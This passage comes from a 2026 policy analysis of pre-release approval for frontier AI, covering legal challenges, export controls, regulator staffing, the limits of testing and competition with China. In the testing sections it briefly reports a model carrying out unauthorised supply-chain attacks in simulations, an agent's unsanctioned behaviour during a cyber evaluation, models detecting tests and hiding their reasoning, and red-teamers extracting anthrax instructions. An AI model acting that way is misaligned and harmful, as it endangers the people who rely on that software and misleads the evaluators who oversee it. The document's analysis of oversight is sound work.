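Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority vote. Suppose an AI commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes to act. Under a law that requires a licence before release, those three cannot approve an ally's model alone, but they can keep a critic's model off the market by refusing to vote for it. Under a law that only lets the commission block releases, they cannot block a critic's model alone, but they can let an ally's dangerous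 model through. The president could also dismiss the other two members. The commission could then not act, which would stop every new release under the licensing law and none under the blocking law. A supermajority rule therefore protects the public from unsafe models better under a licensing law, but protects developers from retaliation better under a blocking law.

*Slaughter* left open whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials, who might include the people running the tests. Independent verification organisations, whose staff do not work for the president, would provide some protection. The government would still have to make the final decision, as it does under MONITOR, because courts do not let private bodies exercise public power without supervision.

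Approval regulation can work without protecting the regulator's leaders from dismissal by the president. The FDA has approved drugs for decades under commissioners the president could dismiss. Without that protection, though, a developer depends more on rules that officials must follow and courts can enforce.

### Standards, reasons, deadlines and appeals

The Constitution requires a fair procedure before the government takes away someone's property. To decide what is fair, courts consider how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and what additional safeguards would cost the government.

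A company that already has a licence is in a stronger legal position than one still applying, because due process protects existing rights, not the hope of gaining them. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after a crash without first considering whether he might have been at fault. But in 1972 it held that a lecturer on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when his university did not renew it. Mark and Scher suggest AI licences that expire unless the regulator renews them, so that developers do not acquire a permanent right.

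In an emergency, officials can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1908 for the seizure of spoiled food. A regulator could probably suspend a dangerous model immediately, but it would then have to give the developer a prompt chance to respond.

A developer can't make much use of a hearing if the standard is classified, as it is under the June order. Congress could let judges and security-cleared lawyers examine whatever has to stay secret. Courts already have procedures for classified evidence in criminal trials.

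A company could also claim that officials had singled it out. In 2000, the Supreme Court let a homeowner proceed with such a claim against an Illinois village that had demanded a 33-foot strip of land from her but only 15 feet from her neighbours. Mark and Scher think AI developers would rarely win this way, because the government needs only a rational explanation for treating a company differently.

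### Would the export controls have held up?

The June controls on Fable and Mythos had a weak legal basis, but they would also have been hard to challenge.

According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the department's letter restricted foreign nationals from all countries and did not identify a military-intelligence use. The department also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. That power fits the restrictions better, but the regulations exempt some widely available software, and Anthropic had a plausible claim to the exemption, according to the essay. The government could answer that Anthropic had offered the public a service and never published the software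 itself.

Lawyers also disagree about whether using a model amounts to receiving an export. Someone who asks Fable to repair code gets an answer, not the model's weights. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says the Commerce Department's theory treats access to a capability like access to controlled technical knowledge, and that the legal basis for this is open to debate. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Loveless sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible software and technology, and that it is cautious to stop access first and settle the technical argument later.

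Anthropic could have cited Bernstein, whose case was also about an export licence, to argue on free speech grounds. Its due process argument was stronger because, by its account, officials acted on verbal evidence and without a hearing. Anthropic also claimed that other public models could find the same flaws, which is the sort of evidence a company needs to show that officials singled it out.

The main obstacle to a legal challenge is the 2018 export control law, which exempts the department's decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A challenger has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that its decision was arbitrary.

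One customer, an American company with Canadian developers called Legion LegalTech, sued the government over the shutdown (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). The department lifted the controls six days after that report, which let the government argue that a court had nothing left to decide. Judges sometimes hear such cases if the dispute is likely to recur and to end again before a court can rule.

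Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that, in Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, a divided appeals court panel let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. The ruling is only weak evidence of how a licensing system would fare in court, because the government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to restrict what a company sells.

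### Florida's attempt to do without a regulator

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 for deceptive trade practices, negligence and creating a public nuisance. He has asked a judge to impose safeguards that Congress has not imposed. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

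On 28 September Uthmeier requested a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT, and prohibit misleading safety claims (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). In the motion, he uses OpenAI's own calls for restraint against it: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI replied that it wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). News outlets had not reported a ruling by early December.

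This approach requires no new law or agency, and other states could copy it. In an August letter, a group of state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. They also said its products might pose an "imminent risk of substantial and irreparable harm", which resembles what a court must usually find before granting an injunction. Federal preemption might not stop these cases if it covered only state laws written specifically for AI.

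But the request to halt development goes well beyond an ordinary consumer case, in which a judge could order OpenAI to stop misleading Floridians without deciding how it trains models in California. The motion cites reports of tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but Walker and Lotz note that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. OpenAI could also raise a stronger free-speech objection than it could against a licensing law, because a court order is the classic form of prior restraint. A judge without technical staff would have to decide which guardrails were good enough and who counted as independent.

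Uthmeier has a better chance of winning limits on children's data and on safety claims. A settlement could go further if OpenAI agreed to let an outside monitor check its models, but it would cover only OpenAI.

### What to put in the statute

Congress could reduce the legal risks with the following provisions, although most of them have a cost.

| Provision | Challenge it would weaken | Cost |
|---|---|---|
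| Name each power, including any over internal use and open weights, and let the regulator update the thresholds | Lack of authority | Opponents can see exactly what they are voting on |
| List the dangerous capabilities, and forbid officials to consider political views | Free speech | The regulator may be unable to act on a danger nobody listed |
| Set a deadline, after which officials must approve the model or justify a delay in court | Prior restraint | A short-staffed regulator may miss dangerous models |
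| Require written reasons and a fast appeal | Due process | Companies may learn how to game the tests |
| Let emergency orders expire unless a hearing follows within a fixed time, such as 14 days | Due process | Officials may need longer to understand the risk |
| Keep the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part | All of them | What remains may not work well alone |

A developer could still ask a judge to suspend the law while its case continued. If the judge agreed and the case took a year, the company could release several models before the regulator won. Congress could shorten the wait by sending every challenge directly to one appeals court and setting a deadline for its decision.

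## Could a government staff the body and test models in time?

Courts are more likely to accept a review that ends by a fixed date, but the agency then needs enough skilled staff to finish on time. Britain comes closest to having enough. The EU AI Office has strong powers but few staff, and CAISI has little money and no powers of its own.

### Four agencies compared

The FDA's drug centre, which reviews most new medicines, shows how large an established approval agency can become. Dashes mark missing official figures.

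| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office | FDA drug centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | — | Over 100 technical staff | Over 140, with 71 in the two main enforcement units | 4,888 at the end of 2025 |
| **Money** | About $15 million in 2026 | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | — | $2.5 billion for the whole human drugs programme |
| **Pay** | Up to about $195,000 on the normal federal scale | £65,000 to £145,000 for most technical jobs in 2025 | Fixed EU scale | Federal scale, with higher rates for some scientists |
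| **Computing** | — | Priority access to a public programme worth over £1.5 billion | — | Not comparable |

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for 2026, and the rest of its money comes from a temporary loan. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 42 people, with nothing left for computing. IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million, including about $6 million for computing, to do everything the administration has assigned to it. The $84 million total is close to what the UK AISI already gets.

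Both parties seem willing to spend more. The White House asked for $27 million for 2027, in a request it wrote before the Mythos announcement. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed that amount in committee, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could say exactly what CAISI would need. NIST, CAISI's parent body, may not have much to spare. Its *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) puts laboratory funding at $844 million in 2026 and the administration's request for 2027 at $729 million.

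The British figures come from the UK AISI itself, except for the extra £120 million, which is in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

Agence Europe reports that the EU AI Office has just over 40 staff in its safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 in that unit and the regulation and compliance unit combined. The Commission expects to add about 40 people during 2027 if the budget allows. That would bring the two units to about 111 people, some of whom would work on other parts of the AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

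An AI regulator would not need thousands of employees, because only a few companies build frontier models, whereas the FDA's drug centre also handles generic medicines and monitors drugs already on sale for side effects. The FDA's way of funding its staff is more relevant than its size. According to FDA's *Fiscal Year 2027* budget document, companies' fees cover $1.8 billion of the $2.5 billion drugs programme. If developers released 24 frontier models a year, a fee of $3.5 million for each would cover IFP's $84 million. Fees would give the regulator some protection from budget cuts, but would make it depend on the companies it regulates for income.

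### Who will take the job?

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for "tours of duty", a few years of public service between other jobs.

Britain has managed to recruit experts to the UK AISI, whose leaders include people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its hiring rules help, because it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, although some jobs require security vetting and several years of residence. American federal agencies mostly hire citizens, which excludes many researchers at the leading laboratories.

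Candidates for the European Commission's enforcement jobs must be EU citizens, pass an EU exam and know a second EU language, according to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The first contract lasts one year, and staff can stay on these contracts for at most six years. Applications for the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found the post still empty in 2025. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had the job by August 2026.

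CAISI's bigger problem is political instability. It began as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it and narrowed its focus to national security. In April 2026 CAISI hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The administration has renamed CAISI again, to include the words "Super Intelligence".

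CAISI has also stopped publishing its test results. In June, Senator Budd's office asked the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff are now instructed to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring CAISI more prominence and money. The arrangement also makes it easier for the White House to change an inconvenient finding, and outsiders would struggle to notice if the findings are secret.

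A large agency like the FDA can survive political cuts that might cripple a small one. The FDA's *Center for Drug Evaluation and Research & Center for Biologics Evaluation* staffing tables show that its drug centre shrank by 19% in the year to December 2025. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, which summarises an analysis by Endpoints News, reports that reviewers still met nearly all their deadlines. Deadlines don't measure the quality of reviews, however, and *USFDA to Hire 2,200 Staff After Major Layoffs* (Farhat, 2026) reports that some employees were struggling. CAISI is much smaller, so losing a fifth of its staff might leave it with nobody who understands biological weapons.

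British politicians have treated the UK AISI more gently. On 30 November 2026 the Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, praised Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, for creating the institute and called it "a global asset".

### How many models would be under review at once?

Little's law, a result from the study of queues, gives a first estimate of the workload:

**L = λ × W**

L is the average number of models under review, λ is the number that arrive each year, and W is the length of a review in years. The law holds as long as the agency keeps up with arrivals over the long run. Suppose companies submit 24 models a year:

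| Length of review | Calculation | Models under review, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 24 × 30/365 | About 2 |
| 45 days | 24 × 45/365 | About 3 |
| 90 days | 24 × 90/365 | About 6 |

The agency would review two models at once on average, but some periods would be busier. If models arrive at random and every review takes exactly 30 days, the agency will be reviewing four or more about 14% of the time. Real releases may be more bunched than this, because companies like to answer a competitor's launch with one of their own.

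Suppose each review keeps 12 people busy for 30 days. The agency would need 24 testers on average and 48 when four models are under review. Forty-eight is more than CAISI could afford and more than the AI Office has in its safety unit. With a 90-day limit, the same 12 people could do the same work more slowly while handling other models, so the agency would not necessarily need three times as many people. Busy periods would be easier to manage, but every developer would wait longer.

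If the agency falls behind, delays grow quickly. An agency that could complete only 20 reviews a year would have eight models waiting after two years, and the next developer in line would wait almost five months for its review to start.

These figures count only public releases. Updates and new tools can also change a model's risks, so they may need separate reviews. A model that fails at a cyberattack may succeed once it has a web browser, or better software for planning and checking for mistakes. IFP notes that evaluators have to experiment with such setups to find out what a model can do. The SAFE draft would also require a test before a company used a model internally, which could mean two reviews of the same system.

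With invented but plausible numbers, the load triples:

| Reason for review | Reviews a year | Days each | Average at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 24 | 30 | 2.0 |
| Internal use | 24 | 30 | 2.0 |
| Major update | 48 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Major new tool | 24 | 10 | 0.7 |
| **Total** | **120** | | **6.0** |

A regulator could reduce the amount of testing by reusing the internal test if the model had not changed, and by checking only a random sample of updates. Automation would also help. The UK AISI has published software that stops a test once the result is precise enough and uses the remaining computing power where results are still uncertain. IFP expects that evaluators could keep running many tests for years after building them. That seems optimistic, because a test stops being useful for comparing models once all the new ones pass it.

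### What can a test establish?

A test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous. It can't prove the opposite nearly as well.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the UK AISI trying to get anthrax instructions out of a chatbot. When it refused, they switched to a custom algorithm. One set of working instructions would prove that the safeguards could fail, but if the chatbot had kept refusing, the experts would have learned only that their methods had not worked so far.

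If a model resists n independent attacks, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 failed attacks, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so a million similar attempts by the public could succeed up to 3,000 times. This estimate assumes that the testers' attacks resemble real ones, but criminals will look for methods that nobody has tried. Testers had found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, for example, but officials were worried about a narrower one soon after its launch.

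Tests are better at comparing models than at predicting how often a model will misbehave in real use. In September 2026 the UK AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This is good evidence that one kind of behaviour had got worse under the same conditions, but a regulator can't infer from it how often the model would do this for real customers.

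Scores can also understate or overstate a model's abilities. A model may fail because the question was faulty, or pass by trying every possible answer. Evaluators sometimes have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out, which is slow, skilled work. Newer models are generally harder to assess because they can often detect when they are being tested and show less of their reasoning.

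Testing carries risks. The UK AISI has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its cyber evaluations. In October the institute described new security measures for its tests and the work it still had to do. An approval agency would need engineers to contain the models as well as scientists to examine them.

So an approval could show only that a model had passed certain tests with certain safeguards switched on, not that the model was safe. That may still be useful, but politicians would have to resist presenting a pass as a guarantee of safety.

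### Could someone else do the work?

Government evaluators working inside AI companies could follow a model during training, leaving less work to do when the developer wanted to release it. Burnham told MPs that independent experts should check developers' work, "potentially embedded within the AI labs" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). This arrangement would save time, but it wouldn't reduce the number of staff needed. Eight evaluators at each of five companies would take 40 people, about as many as CAISI could afford in total.

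Evaluators who share an office with a company's employees may adopt their views and may hope for a job there. In September a Commons committee questioned a related conflict of interest (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Matt Clifford, who chairs ARIA, a public body that funds research, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic without giving up the chair. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits the risk by moving its resident inspectors to another site after at most seven years. An AI regulator could rotate its evaluators every year and bar them from joining a company until two years after they inspected it. But a long ban would deter the people Kratsios wants for tours of duty, so the government might have to pay them while it lasts.

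**Independent verification organisations.** Private verifiers can pay more than a government and hire faster. The September accord may help create a market for them, since its signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. But a developer may choose the verifier most likely to approve its model, and a verifier that gets most of its income from one developer is not much more independent than the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX.

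Unusually good evidence on how to fix this comes from an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Normally each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors routinely reported false readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

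An AI regulator could copy all three changes by assigning the verifiers, paying them from a fund that developers contribute to, and repeating some of their tests. Repeating tests would be harder than in Gujarat, where anyone with the right instrument could measure a chimney again. The regulator would also need the full results. Byrne, an MP, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Companies have legitimate secrets to protect from the public, but a law could forbid them from hiding anything from the regulator.

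A regulator could have the developer write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer might argue that its model cannot design a pathogen, or that it can but its safeguards will stop people from using that ability. Officials would then look for the weakest step in the argument instead of testing everything themselves. Britain made offshore oil operators write safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people.

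A company that wants to release its product has a reason to start from the conclusion that the product is safe. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case, written mainly by its manufacturer, BAE Systems, was full of errors and missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for decades. An outside firm meant to give independent advice didn't catch the problems.

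A regulator could appoint a separate team to look for flaws in each safety case and could require developers to hand over unfavourable results as well as favourable ones. It could also make a named executive responsible for omissions.

Safety cases would save the most government labour, because the developer does the first round of work. Verifiers could then repeat the most important tests, and a small group of officials could check the verifiers and make the decision. The arrangement depends on those officials, because if they can't tell a good test from a bad one, they will end up approving whatever the company or its verifier recommends.

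### A reason to wait, or a result of waiting?

Opponents can reasonably argue that giving a veto to an agency that cannot judge models would be reckless. Supporters reply that the agency will not develop that ability until the law requires it, since Congress has little reason to fund reviewers with nothing to review. CAISI's record fits the supporters' argument, because its annual appropriation stayed at $10 million for three years while models improved greatly.

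Britain and the EU complicate both arguments. The UK AISI built a strong team without any power to compel companies, so a body can develop expertise without legal authority. The EU passed a law, but more than two years later its enforcement units are still short of staff. *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (Kroet, 2024) found that national governments were already questioning the plan to fund the AI Office by reshuffling an existing budget. The difference comes mainly from money, hiring rules and steady political support, all of which a government can provide before it decides how much power the regulator should have.

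Weak capacity is therefore a good reason to delay a licence requirement, but not to delay hiring. The SAFE draft's 18-month wait could be long enough to build a core team if funding arrived the day the president signed the bill. The UK AISI was testing new models within about a year of its creation. If Congress passed the law but left CAISI's budget at $10 million, the same shortage would remain after 18 months.

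## Does competition with China rule out approval before release?

Even a well-staffed regulator would need weeks to review each model, and opponents say American developers cannot spare them while Chinese companies are close behind. Their argument has four steps:

1. Approval before release delays new models.
2. The delay narrows a country's lead over its rival.
3. A country that loses its lead is less secure.
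4. So no country will regulate first.

### How the argument shortened the American review window

On 21 May 2026, President Trump declined to sign a draft order asking developers for up to 90 days of early access. Twelve days later, he signed an order that asks for 30 days.

Trump explained that "we're leading China" and that he did not want to endanger that lead. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks had called Trump to warn that voluntary review could become de facto licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks also feared a later administration could make the reviews compulsory.

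The leaked draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints in full, shows that the 90-day review was not compulsory. It describes a "voluntary framework" and rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* says the review was already compulsory. The discrepancy may come from an early unsigned draft that, according to Tom's Hardware, would have made vetting mandatory.

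So the China argument helped cut a voluntary delay by two-thirds. It may not have been the only reason. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation", and Politico reported that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

The same rivalry can also lead to more control. Ten days after signing the order, the administration restricted Anthropic's models on national security grounds. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, thinks the purpose of American oversight has shifted from protecting the public from AI to strengthening the nation through it. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the June restrictions could help Chinese companies develop competing models and sell them abroad.

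### How much of the lead would a review use up?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself estimated the gap at three to six months, according to the think tank CFR.

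Gaps in test scores are harder to interpret, and they don't measure how many months the Chinese developers need to catch up. Stanford's AI Index put the best Chinese model only 2.7% behind, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). On a later index from the company Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. But 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, notes that Artificial Analysis made its tests harder in October, and that the Kimi model, which now ranks twelfth in the world, ranked fourth on the old ones.

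The next table compares possible delays with Epoch's shortest, average and longest gaps.

| Delay | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 7-month lead | Share of a 14-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days (GPT-5.6) | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| 30 days (signed order) | 25% | 14% | 7% |
| 90 days (May draft) | 74% | 42% | 21% |
| 6 months (a fast FDA review) | 150% | 86% | 43% |

A month's review would use up a modest part of the average lead over Chinese developers, while an FDA-length review would use up most of it. These estimates assume that Chinese developers keep working at full speed and that the company under review would otherwise have released its model immediately. If some of the review overlaps with the company's own testing, the delay is shorter.

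### Delaying a release is not the same as delaying development

A developer can train its next model while officials test the finished one. If a company finishes a model every four months and each one waits 30 days for approval, customers always get its models a month late, but the delay never grows.

If the company had to stop work during each review, every cycle would take five months instead of four. A rival that kept working would gain a month per cycle and close a seven-month gap in just under three years.

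Delaying a release still has drawbacks, because it postpones user feedback and revenue that could pay for more computing power. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the May draft but conceded that 90 days is "a real cost in a fast-moving race", because a company that takes part ships later than one that doesn't.

Requiring approval before internal use could reduce the American lead more than requiring it before release. CFR suggests that the gap with China may be widening because American companies use AI to speed up work on their next models, and 祁 makes a similar argument. If they are right, making researchers wait to use their best model would also delay its successor.

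Releasing a model early can shrink a lead, because competitors can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic accuses four Chinese companies of collecting at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. One of them, MiniMax, reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of that model's release. SCSP, a think tank focused on technological competition, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified these counts and that Chinese engineers have also made real advances. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying American models, delaying an American release also delays that progress.

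### Does a smaller lead make a country less safe?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks competition with China rules out approval before release. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

But a lead protects a country only if someone uses the extra time. Under the June order, trusted partners are meant to use it to fix flaws, which requires holding back the public release. The government can also use the model for defence during the review, so in a short delay the developer loses sales but the country still has the technology.

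A security review can also protect the lead directly. Thieves who copy a model's weights get in a day what took its developer months to build, so a review that prevents such a theft could save far more time than it takes.

Safeguards on American models may already have kept some abilities out of Chinese ones. In July, British and American evaluators tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain the gap, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and so keep the answers out of any data copied from its models. That is plausible, but Moonshot may also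 have trained Kimi K3 less on such tasks.

### When would a country regulate first?

Suppose two countries each decide whether to require reviews. Requiring them costs a country *c* and gives it a safety benefit *b*. Each country also gains *s* if the other requires reviews, because dangerous models can harm people abroad. If only one country requires reviews, it falls behind and loses *r*, which the other gains.

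With the invented values *b* = 4, *c* = 4, *s* = 2 and *r* = 3, the payoffs are as follows, with the American one first:

| | China reviews | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| **US reviews** | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| **US does not** | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

Each country does better without reviews, whatever the other does, although both prefer joint reviews to none. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the situation that the race argument assumes. Changing only *b* gives different results:

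| Benefit of own review (*b*) | Both review | Reviews alone | Only the other reviews | Neither reviews | The country's preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 | Review, even alone |
| 4 | 2 | −3 | 5 | 0 | Review only if both must |
| 1 | −1 | −6 | 5 | 0 | Never review |

In general, a country will review alone if *b* is greater than *c* + *r*. It wants reviews only as part of a joint arrangement if *b* is between *c* − *s* and *c* + *r*, and it doesn't want them at all if *b* is less than *c* − *s*.

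A 30-day check that lets development continue keeps *c* and *r* small, so a government needs less evidence of danger to act alone. A discovery such as Mythos's hacking ability raises *b*, which may be why the US government restricted two of its own leading developers in June without waiting for China to do the same.

### Market access and open weights

A country that regulates first can apply its rules to foreign competitors too. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, and an American law could require Chinese developers to pass the same tests as American ones before selling to Americans. The law could not stop them from selling unreviewed models in other countries, which is part of Stratfor's concern.

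Chinese developers also face checks at home. According to The Next Web, AI companies complained that compulsory testing would put them at a disadvantage against Chinese firms with no equivalent requirements. China does not require comparable tests for catastrophic risks, but developers there must still file with the government before launching a public chatbot. China has thus accepted some delay for a purpose it considers important.

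Open-weight models are a harder problem because anyone can download one from a foreign site, whether or not an American regulator has approved it. A law could stop American cloud companies from hosting an unapproved model and businesses from using it, but criminals would ignore the law. NIST (2026) points out that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

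Kimi K3, which Moonshot planned to release with open weights, is an example of what would remain available. It completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulation had no active defenders, but the evaluators concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. If a regulator keeps a dangerous ability off the American market, defenders may have only about four months before a comparable ability is freely available. The evidence on Kimi K3 suggests that they may have longer to prepare for advanced hacking. The review gives defenders time, so it is less useful if nobody uses that time to fix vulnerable systems.

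### Certifying countries instead of companies

An international agreement could bring in countries that would not regulate alone. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions. The organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each country enforces them on its own developers. National regulators would still license or inspect the companies.

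Certified countries would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. Aviation works in a similar way. A United Nations agency audits national safety regulators, and the FAA can stop airlines from adding routes to the United States if their home country falls short.

Trade penalties would change the payoff table. Suppose the United States requires reviews and excludes China from its market unless China joins, and exclusion would reduce China's payoff by 4. China's payoff from refusing to join would fall from 5 to 1, so it would do better to join and get 2. The United States could then safely go first. But China might retaliate, and exclusion would also hurt American companies that buy from or sell to China.

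The plan has other weaknesses. Auditors can confirm that a country has a competent regulator and still miss a secret project. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move risky work to a military laboratory. In a 2023 proposal on superintelligence, OpenAI's leaders suggested a more intrusive authority, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most capable projects directly. Such inspections would make cheating harder but require governments to give foreigners access to some of their most sensitive technology.

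### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments have made much less ambitious commitments. Trump's visit to Beijing in May produced new channels for consultation, but it was unclear how useful they would be, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Officials held talks on AI shortly before the leaders met again in Washington in September (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

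At the Washington summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), but they did not make clear which incidents would require its use (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

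Bessent came closest to discussing approval on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This extended a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden about nuclear weapons. On the same day, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

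None of these agreements requires either country to test a model or delay its release. Shared testing methods would still be useful, because neither government could check the other's compliance with a joint standard without agreeing on how to measure it.

### Which reviews does the argument count against?

Competition with China is a weak objection to a review that lasts about a month, has a firm deadline and lets development continue. Early access meets these conditions, and a licence could too if Congress set a deadline. An open-ended licence is harder to defend, because delays at an understaffed agency could erase the entire US lead even if the agency never refused a model.

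The objection is strongest against approval before training, long waits before internal use, and limits on how quickly capabilities grow. These measures slow the developer's own progress, and a competitor without them could gain more ground with each generation of models. Short waits, like the 14 days Anthropic already imposes on itself, would do less damage.

Blocking an American open-weight model also makes little sense if an equally capable Chinese one is already available to download. The public would gain little protection, and developers who wanted open weights would use the Chinese model instead.

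But some of the most serious dangers arise before release, as in the Hugging Face break-in. An agreement with China would be most valuable for controls on training and internal use, because either country is least likely to adopt those alone.
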